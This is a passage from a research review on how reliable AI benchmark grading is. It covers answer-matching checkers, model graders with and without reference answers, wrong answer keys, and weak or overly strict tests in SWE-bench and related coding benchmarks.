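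Strict answer matching can also distort a ranking. On PHYBench, a benchmark that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, the original checker often gave no credit for a correct formula written in a different form. Under that checker, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. After the review, GPT-5.6-Sol led by 90.2% to 89.9%, which is effectively a tie on 87 questions. The review may have helped GPT-5.6-Sol by removing questions it had failed, but the original 20-point gap was clearly a poor measure of the models' physics ability.

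Even without such differences between systems, errors can make close rankings meaningless. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the tasks in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, contain errors. At that rate, the ranking cannot reliably separate the top system from the next 20.

### Reporting a range

Evaluators often do not know a checker's error rates, but they can still report how much the score depends on unverified submissions. Suppose 300 of 500 patches pass the tests, and reviewers have confirmed that 200 of these are correct but have not examined the other 100. The system has solved 60% of the tasks if all the unexamined patches are correct, and 40% if they are all wrong. Nafis calls these the all-correct and all-wrong values. This range assumes that the 200 patches that failed the tests are wrong.

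Nafis points out that a SWE-bench score counts every patch as correct unless a test rejects it. Stronger tests can therefore only lower the score, towards the value it would have if all the accepted patches were wrong.

Comparing two systems takes more care. Nafis gives an example in which methods A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

- On one bug, A's patch is correct and B's fails.
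- On another, both choose the same patch, so it cannot separate them.
- On the other two bugs, one method's patch fails and the other's passes but has had no review. A has the unreviewed patch on one of these bugs, and B has it on the other.

A leads B by 50 points if only A's unreviewed patch is correct, and they tie if only B's is. Because a tie is possible, the comparison is unresolved. A further test that shows B's patch is wrong would settle it, since A would then lead by at least 25 points.

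Without the bug that A clearly won, no amount of testing could decide the comparison, because tests can only show that patches are wrong, and the methods tie if both unreviewed patches are wrong. They also tie if both are correct, but either method could be ahead by 33 points if one patch is correct and the other is wrong. Evaluators therefore have to consider every combination of unknown verdicts, not just all wrong and all correct.

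Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for 488 bugs. Only 3.9% of the patches lacked a verdict, but they left 4 of 16 comparisons undecided. Treating the unknown patches as wrong, as researchers often do, would have produced apparent wins of 1.0 to 3.1 points in three of those four. Later evidence confirmed these wins, but the original data had not established them. The fourth comparison was still undecided after 34.7 hours of computing time on tests. Re-running failed copies of developers' fixes, which could show that patches were correct, decided it in 0.8 hours.

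However, the ranges can be too wide to be useful. In another of Nafis's datasets, they settled none of 51 comparisons. The ranges also leave out sampling error, which can matter on its own. Nafis cites work by Liu and colleagues in which statistical tests could not separate any neighbouring pair among the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified.

### Different denominators and disputed labels

Published error rates are hard to use in these formulas because studies often calculate them from different groups of submissions. Wu and colleagues audited 33 studies and reports on how researchers decide whether a bug fix is correct. In one study, two test generators together exposed 51 of 189 patches as wrong, or 27%. In another, generated tests exposed 274 of 381, or 72%. These rates aren't directly comparable because the 381 patches had all been labelled wrong beforehand, while the 189 included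 correct patches, which no valid test should reject. The studies also used different time limits and different sources for their labels.

The denominator can also change within a single study. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, generated tests checked patches written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 229 patches that passed, 50 failed the hidden tests. After the model used the generated tests to revise its work, 251 patches passed them, and 64 of those failed the hidden tests. The failure rate among accepted patches rose from 21.8% to 25.5%, but the number that passed both sets of tests also rose, from 179 to 187.

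To measure r and a, researchers must also decide which submissions are correct. They often compare a patch's behaviour with that of the reference solution, which can mislabel a valid alternative as wrong. If the checker passes that alternative, the researchers record a false acceptance that did not happen, and if the checker fails it, they miss a false rejection. SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, found that its new tests depended on details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them.

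Human review does not always establish whether a patch is correct. In one study in the audit, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and were unanimous on only 118. Another study, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and found 260 that behaved differently from the reference solution. Its researchers inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Between 29% and 95% of the inspected patches were therefore wrong, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting uncertain cases separately instead of counting them as correct or wrong.

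## How reliable is grading against a reference answer?

A checker can return the wrong verdict even when the reference answer is correct, because it can misjudge whether a submission gives the same answer. The three main ways to check are comparing the text, testing whether two numbers or formulas are equal, and having a language model judge whether the answers are the same.

### Three ways to compare

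Exact match accepts an answer only if its text is identical to a reference answer. It rarely passes a wrong answer, but it fails many correct ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured both errors on 141 answers that two language models gave to factual questions. Exact match failed 48 of the 115 answers that human annotators judged correct, or 42%, and passed none of the 26 wrong ones. It would have given the models a score of 48%, although they were right 82% of the time. Many of the rejected answers were paraphrases. Accepting any answer that contains a reference answer reduced the false rejections to 19 but passed two wrong answers.

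In mathematics, a program can check whether two answers are equal even if they are written differently, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a popular program of this kind, math-verify, and a range of model graders on 1,000 questions. Each question had a reference answer, one correct response and one wrong response, so random guessing would be right half the time.

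| Type of answer | math-verify | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 85.6% | 94.8% | 98.0% |
| Formulas and other expressions | 75.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Free text | 51.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

Math-verify does little better than guessing outside mathematics, and even on formulas it gets about a quarter of the verdicts wrong.

Evaluators can avoid comparing formulas by asking for numerical answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem was originally to find the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons inside a material. The team added values for the axion's speed and the material's properties, and asked for the rate at two masses.

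Checking a formula by its numerical value can pass a wrong answer if the test value is poorly chosen. For example, x² and 2x both give 4 when x is 2. An awkward value such as 16.6 makes a coincidence unlikely. Physicists also use different conventions, which can give different numbers for the same quantity. After the final runs, the team found two problems whose conventions were not fully specified, and changed the answer key to accept every convention that had come up in the runs. A system that used another reasonable convention would still fail those problems.

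Model graders handle differences in wording much better, but they make mathematical mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that these graders often reject a correct list of values because its order differs from the reference, or a correct formula because it isn't simplified. GPT-4o judged 97% of whole-number answers correctly but only 78% of equations.

These graders do much worse on contentious cases. Yan and colleagues built a harder test from responses on which five good model graders had split three to two. They had people review 2,000 of these responses and kept 1,000 after removing unsuitable ones. On this test, gpt-oss-120b was right 87.9% of the time, math-verify 76.0% and GPT-4o 72.6%. Rejecting every response would have scored 70.9%, almost as high as GPT-4o, because 709 of the responses were wrong. These cases came from a pool of about 1.45 million responses and are not typical. Such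 cases matter most when two systems have close scores, because a few disputed verdicts can then decide which one leads.

### What a reference adds to a model grader

A model can also grade without a reference, by judging whether a response looks right. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues, who created the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, described giving the grader a reference solution. Later experiments measured how much this helps.

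Yan and colleagues ran 12 of their graders with and without the reference answer. Without it, accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points for 11 of them. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, making five times as many mistakes. The exception was the smallest model, which did worse than guessing with or without the answer.

Without a reference, graders tend to be too generous. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models grade answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Every grader overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points. The problem gets worse as the evaluated systems improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both to solve problems and to grade solutions without references, and found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect. Iyengar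 found a similar pattern when tests check programs. A reference answer should help because the grader can compare final answers without having to find the flaw in a convincing argument.

References can help even when a task has no single right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately 11 graders could identify which of two responses people had preferred, on five sets of open-ended tasks. The graders averaged 72.3% accuracy with a standard prompt and no reference, and 79.1% with a new prompt and a reference written by GPT-4o.

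Some of this improvement came from the prompt. The team's own prompt reached 73.7% without a reference, and an older prompt that included GPT-4o's references but gave little guidance on how to use them reached 74.0%. The graders apparently needed both the reference and clear instructions.

Weak graders gained the most from references. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B, initially the best grader, rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. This makes sense if the reference mainly passes on knowledge from a stronger model. However, Shi and colleagues found that references edited by people also helped leading models, though they tested this on only one of the five datasets.

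If no stronger model or expert is available, a grader can answer the question itself and use its own answer as the reference. Lin and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro this beat ordinary step-by-step grading only for models that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. They don't expect the same threshold on other tasks. A grader whose own answer is wrong risks failing correct submissions that disagree with it. Shi and colleagues' results suggest the benefit is modest. With the same prompt, self-written references raised average accuracy by 1.0 point, and references written by GPT-4o raised it by 1.7 points.

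### One right answer or many

A reference can be useless, or even harmful, when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, different kinds of information and compared its verdicts with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the grader flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5.

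On questions with one right answer, the reference raised the grader's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the background passage that contained the answer. Part of the reference's advantage is almost automatic, because a correct submission repeats the reference, giving the grader little reason to reject it. A fairer comparison is the share of wrong answers the grader caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage.

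The team also had the grader look for factual errors in 632 sentences from summaries of news articles. For each sentence, the reference was a human-written summary of the same article.

| What the grader saw besides the summary | Correct sentences it flagged as wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
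| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Suppose an article reports that a factory fire injured three people and that the factory will reopen in March. The reference summary mentions only the injuries, and the submitted summary mentions only the reopening. The submission is accurate, but a grader that has only the reference flags an error because the reference doesn't mention the reopening. The grader needs the full article to check accuracy, since the reference contains just one acceptable selection of its facts.

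The small drop from 0.565 to 0.552 could be chance, so the reference alone probably made no difference. The drop from 0.769 to 0.618 is much larger and appeared in two repeat runs. Even with the article available, the grader behaved much as it did with only the reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article, though they did not test this explanation. The summary result comes from one grader and one collection of articles, and the team describes its experiment on single-answer questions as exploratory.

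This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that references and better instructions together raised graders' accuracy on summaries from 70.2% to 74.5%. But their graders were choosing the better of two responses. If both responses contain accurate details missing from the reference, the grader may mark both down and still choose correctly. A grader that judges whether each sentence is true has no second response to offset its mistakes. A reference may therefore be good enough for ranking responses to an open-ended task but a poor basis for passing or failing them.

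### When the grader disagrees with the key

Evaluators usually assume that a model grader will follow the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For each question, they prepared one submission that matched the original answer and one that matched the replacement. A grader that follows the reference should pass whichever submission matches it, even if the reference is wrong.

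The table shows how often some of the 13 graders did so on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was an answer of the same type from a different question.

| Grader | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with extended reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

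The graders often rejected a submission that clearly matched the reference. This problem disappeared when the replacement reference was the answer the grader itself would have given, so the graders had not misunderstood the task. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current graders, but GPT-5 and the Qwen model with extended reasoning lost far less accuracy in their own tests, which suggests otherwise. The random replacements were also often absurd, and real answer keys seldom contain such mistakes. With plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, to 77.1%, though that is still a large drop.

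Overriding the reference answer can help when the reference is wrong, because a grader with the right answer may pass a correct submission. But the grader will also fail correct submissions when the reference is right and the grader is wrong. The score then depends partly on the grader's own answers, so two graders using the same reference can give the same system different scores.

Kumar and colleagues found what may be the same effect without a reference answer. Their grader flagged 20% of correct answers as wrong when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. They suspect that the question led the grader to produce its own answer and use that as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is not certain.

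### Answers missing from the key

An answer key can be incomplete even if every answer in it is correct, as with the list of famous Dutch soccer players. Keys also go out of date when the correct answer changes.

Feng and colleagues tested a model grader on 624 answers to factual questions. Given only the reference answers, the grader passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 correct ones, mostly because the list of references was incomplete. Recognising every paraphrase of the listed answers wouldn't fix this, because the missing answers aren't on the list in any wording.

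The team found the same imbalance in EVOUNA, a public collection of answers that people labelled by comparing them with references. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled incorrect are factually right, while about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

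Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise consults Wikipedia passages that it found using only the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers lost an average of 0.082 in credit with FactForm, compared with 0.198 with the best of eight other graders. But wrong answers received an average of 0.073, up from 0.027. This is an improvement if the two errors matter equally, but not if the evaluator mainly wants to avoid passing wrong answers.

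False rejections can also distort decisions that depend on the score. Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose between ways to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right. Exact match had marked many correct answers wrong, so it favoured methods that gave those answers low confidence. If a company showed users only answers with at least 80% confidence, the chosen methods would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the model's own estimates, but only 8 more wrong ones. When the team repeated the experiment on new questions, the difference in the quality of the estimates was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

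### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so researchers can look for wrong keys among the questions that almost every system fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, did this for several statistics exams by checking the exam materials for each multiple-choice question on which at most one model was marked correct. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high school exam. One question asked for three sampling methods in order, and its key had the first two reversed. Other questions that nearly every model failed were hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

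Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, automates the search for wrong reference answers. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and each question's characteristics together. More able models should do better on a sound question, so if they do worse, the reference answer may be wrong. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land also found that benchmark developers had copied wrong labels from older datasets into new ones.

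Both methods rely on good models being right more often than the key. They would miss a wrong key if most models made the same mistake.

Hard benchmarks are especially prone to wrong reference answers because few people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version, cites a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the original's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The revision sets aside a group of questions that are still in dispute.

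FrontierMath had a similar problem, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its questions, which often take researchers hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after people checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

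Epoch AI does not report how many of these problems had a wrong reference answer and how many had a faulty question, so the share with wrong reference answers is unknown. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If so, the old version was much better for comparing models than for measuring how much of the mathematics they could do.

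### When the system is right and the experts are wrong

Many of the experts who contributed problems to Chandra and colleagues' TheoPhysEval started from a calculation in one of their own papers and changed some details. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the equations and solve them. Other researchers would first have had to reconstruct the original calculation, which the team estimates would have taken several days.

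OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, gave the reference answer on most of the problems. The team first marked several of its other answers wrong, but when they reviewed these with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

The remaining problem asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve, and no other model solved it either. The team says that the solution involves some play on the question's terms and that the problem does not convert well to a numerical answer, so this failure is not a clear sign of weakness in physics.

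Rechecking only apparent failures can bias a score upwards, as in the physics review by Ansari and colleagues, but that risk is small here. The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so Astra was unlikely to match a wrong reference answer by accident. The risk is greater in multiple choice, where a guessing system will sometimes pick the same wrong option as the key. The team ran each agent only once, which adds more uncertainty because another run might have scored slightly differently.

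### Why wrong keys matter more for better systems

As on ImageNet-Hard, errors in the answer key account for a growing share of a system's failures as the system improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. Suppose also that each of three systems is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, and never gives the key's wrong answer.

| Questions the system answers correctly | Score | Mismatches with the key | Mismatches where the system is right |
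|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 57.0% | 430 | 30 (7%) |
| 900 | 85.5% | 145 | 45 (31%) |
| 980 | 93.1% | 69 | 49 (71%) |

When the weakest system's answer doesn't match the key, the system is almost always wrong. The strongest system makes fewer errors than the people who wrote the key, so its mismatches usually come from errors in the key. Chandra and colleagues therefore could not assume that Astra's apparent failures were real, and a key that was good enough for earlier models may not be good enough for later ones.

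Wrong keys also make it hard to compare the best systems. A system that answers 990 questions correctly is better than one that answers 980, but they differ by only 10 questions, while 50 have wrong keys. If the weaker system happens to give the key's wrong answer on a dozen of those and the stronger system on none, the weaker system will score higher.

Some of the remaining failures are real, and a faulty key makes them easy to dismiss. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove as many wrong labels and ambiguities as they could. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some simple questions, including elementary-school word problems. The team studied these failures and found kinds of problems that the models consistently got wrong, which nobody had identified before because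 errors in the keys hid them.

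## How often do tests accept wrong code or reject correct code?

Weak tests are an old problem in programming contests. In some olympiad tasks from 2003 to 2005, wrong algorithms scored high marks on the official tests. As with the leap-year function, random test data often misses the inputs that expose a mistake. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A naive program that follows each path separately is fast on random trees, because their branches are short. It exceeds the time limit, which contests count as a failure, on a tree that forms one long chain, but a random generator will almost never produce such a tree.

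Benchmarks for language models had the same weakness. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, to about 80 times as many tests. It made some of them by altering existing inputs, such as by repeating an item in a list. Scores fell because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

### Running two patches on the same inputs

New tests need correct expected outputs, so the oracle problem arises again. Differential testing avoids this problem by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour. If one version contains the reference solution, that version's behaviour serves as the expected output.

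Wang, Pradel and Liu applied this to SWE-bench Verified in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the PatchDiff study mentioned earlier, which examined 877 passing patches from three coding agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original contributor edited, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. As a simpler first check, the team ran all of the developers' tests, and 7.8% of the patches failed at least one that the reference solution passed. Removing these patches lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

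The team then used PatchDiff, a tool that shows a language model both patches and asks for tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch to avoid mistaking random failures for real differences. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the 877 patches, and the developers' full set of tests had missed most of these.

Some of the differences are clearly defects. In one task, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, gave an error when creating a point with real coordinates while automatic evaluation was off, because it wrongly classified the coordinates as imaginary. The reference solution corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while an agent called CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches remove the false error, but CodeStory's also allows points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed this by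 creating such a point.

Other differences between a generated patch and the reference solution may not matter. The plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users saved certain figures to a file. CodeStory's patch stopped the crash but left a reloaded figure without its canvas, the object that draws it. The reference solution kept the canvas available. The bug report doesn't specify whether a reloaded figure needs a canvas. A test can also use an input for which the program has no defined behaviour, and then neither the generated patch nor the reference solution is wrong.

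This is why Wang and colleagues could not tell whether most of the patches they inspected by hand were correct. From the ones they judged wrong, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about 6 points. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts every uncertain patch as correct. Counting every difference as a defect would cut the scores by 17 points on average, which is almost certainly too much.

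### Checking new tests against a contest's verdict

Contest problems are easier to study because the contest website can supply an independent verdict on each program. HardTests used these verdicts to compare its own tests with those in an older collection, TACO. It made harder inputs by having a model describe plausible but flawed programs and write code to generate inputs that would make them fail. It then ran up to eight human-written solutions on each input and kept expected outputs only when at least two solutions largely agreed.

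The table shows results for programs written by two language models and by people, averaged over four levels of difficulty. The people wrote their programs for a different set of problems.

| Programs by | Passing programs that were correct, TACO | Same, HardTests | Correct programs that failed, TACO | Same, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 79.2% | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 93.2% | 24.6% | 3.5% |
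| People | 81.5% | 79.1% | 19.2% | 7.0% |

The older tests often made both kinds of error. They rejected about a fifth of correct programs, and on the hardest problems only 18% of the Qwen programs they accepted were correct, compared with 56% for HardTests. The 18% is low partly because Qwen rarely solves these problems. When few programs are correct, even a modest false acceptance rate means that most of the accepted programs are wrong, as with the positive HIV tests in East Africa.

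On all but the hardest problems, the new tests accepted more wrong programs written by people than the old tests did. He et al. suggest that their tests are mainly good at catching slow programs. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30% of the models' wrong programs but only 15% of people's. Tests that work well on one group's programs can therefore work less well on another's.

### Adding tests to SWE-bench

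No contest website can judge bug fixes, so researchers who strengthen SWE-bench's tests have to decide for themselves which patches are wrong. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. Two team members reviewed each disagreement. One task asked seaborn, a library for statistical charts, to handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test used data with values missing from both variables. An IBM agent's patch passed that test but gave an error when only one variable had missing values.

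The team found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 92 wrong patches that had passed them. It found another 79 wrong patches by repairing the program that reads the test results, which could mistake a comment for a test's name when a result took up two lines of the log. Nearly half of the wrong patches found in SWE-bench Verified had therefore been accepted because of this program rather than weak tests. Across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the team counted 345 wrong patches.

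The corrections were small, but they changed the rank of 11 of 45 systems on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite. Amazon's agent had led SWE-bench Verified by 55.0% to 54.2%, but after the correction it tied with the runner-up at 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project, found far more errors. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the reference solution affects but the original tests never run. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the reference solution. Whenever a faulty version passed all the tests so far, the model wrote another test to catch it.

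The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems that had passed the original tests. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all 30 systems changed rank. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The method had a similar effect on a sample of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger code changes. Systems scored much lower on SWE-Bench Pro at the time, so a benchmark can evidently be hard and still have weak tests.

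Some of the 2,184 patches may not be wrong. In one task, Django developers wanted to change how the library passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test uses a password that is already text, but the new test uses a number, and 25 patches fail because they do not convert it. Yu and colleagues call these patches incorrect, but their summary of the request does not mention passwords that are not text. Without the 53 tasks in which the team had to correct overly strict new tests, the share of rejected patches falls to 15.2% and the average drop in scores to 11.2 points.

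### Writing tests for each submission

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a tool that examines each passing submission separately. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task's instructions, looks for any that the submission may violate, and writes tests for them. The tool discards a test if the reference solution fails it. A second agent then decides whether the instructions require the tested behaviour, without inferring the requirements from the reference solution.

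One rejected submission was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record the image files that belong to each album, and the instructions explicitly required a new database column to store them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that used the column but never created it. The submission passed the benchmark's tests because the only relevant one checked whether the program could find an image file in a folder.

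Yao and colleagues applied the tool to 4,487 passing submissions from five benchmarks and rejected 34.4% of them.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Share rejected | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
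| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for four-fifths of the rejections. The SWE-Marathon figure covers only two tasks. The DeepSWE result is surprising because its developers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from project history. Its tasks are long, so there may be more requirements for a test to miss.

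These percentages are shares of passing submissions, whereas the false acceptance rate, *a*, in the formula for correcting scores is the share of wrong submissions that pass. On SWE-bench Verified, 195 submissions failed the tests, and Yao and colleagues rejected 61 of those that passed. If all 195 failing submissions were wrong, the tests accepted 61 of 256 wrong submissions, so *a* was about 24%. If some of the failing submissions were correct, *a* was higher.

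The tool's verdicts are uncertain when instructions are vague. A cheaper version applies tests written for one submission to other submissions for the same task. It rejected 1,863 submissions on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit had rejected only about half of these. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous instructions. In one DeepSWE task, the instructions introduced a setting that records whether a text window is "following the end" of its contents, but did not specify its value when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 submissions used a different value from the reference solution. The team's rules classify such a case as a fault in the instructions.

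About 8% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong according to TestJack, 11% according to PatchDiff, and 20% according to SWE-ABS. The three teams studied different systems, which may explain some of the gap. Their standards also differed. TestJack requires every test to have a basis in the instructions, while SWE-ABS bases its tests partly on the reference solution. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, they agreed with only half of its rejections in their own audit.

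### Correct patches that fail

All of these projects re-examined patches that had passed. OpenAI started from the failures in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

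- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the fix.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description did not ask for.
- The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a test that can reject correct code. The issue is a request for one of Pylint's components to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The test file imports "get_annotation", a function written by the contributor who made the original change, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that reads type hints correctly but gives its function a different name fails at the import, before any tests run.

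The tests for one SymPy task are too wide. The task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in a function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed because they had not fixed the other two.

OpenAI attributes all the flaws to tests that reject correct solutions in its summary, but to the tests, the description or both in its detailed results. Either way, the audit concerns correct work that fails, so some later papers are wrong to cite it as evidence that tests accept wrong work.

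In the same post OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, partly because it had found much more contamination in SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined these tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The tasks had four kinds of flaw:

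- Overly strict tests required details that the instructions left open.
- Underspecified instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced.
- Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass.
- Misleading instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false acceptances, while the other flaws mostly cause false rejections. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both could have missed flaws in those tasks.

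OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but models can score above 70% because they can pass some of the broken tasks. The best models had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if they had solved every sound task, they must also have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these tasks are easier than they should be because their tests are weak. On others, a model may guess the detail that a strict test requires or know it from training.

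### Loosening the tests

Proving that a test is too strict is harder than proving that it is too weak. One wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may just be wrong. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Hu tried to get around this by loosening suspect tests and regrading old patches.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were first asked whether each task's tests would accept every reasonable fix based on the task's description. A task was flagged as overspecified only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier reviews had already classified, this procedure flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so it may do worse on borderline ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro.

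Claude then loosened the tests in the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu accepted a new version of the tests only if the unrepaired code still failed, the reference solution passed, and patches that had passed the old tests still passed. They used the accepted versions to regrade 2,186 patches from the top 30 systems. These patches had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 1,331 of them (61%) now passed.

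Some of the 61% are convincing. In one Django task, a login form had lost its limit on username length. The original test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255, but many patches store it as the text "255", which produces exactly the same web page. Once the test checked the page instead, 22 of 23 regraded patches passed.

In one Pylint task, the program should store its data according to a common standard, and the issue names the folder that the standard prescribes. The original test requires a different folder, and none of the top 30 systems passed it. All 30 passed the loosened test, but that test accepts almost any folder with "pylint" in its path, including a temporary one that the issue gives no reason to use.

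Loosening any test can let wrong patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control experiment on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They told Claude that the tests were fine but to loosen one requirement anyway. Of 417 patches that had previously failed, 29% passed the loosened tests. Most of those that passed came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches, and those from four of the five tasks were incomplete, fixing the reported case but missing a related one.

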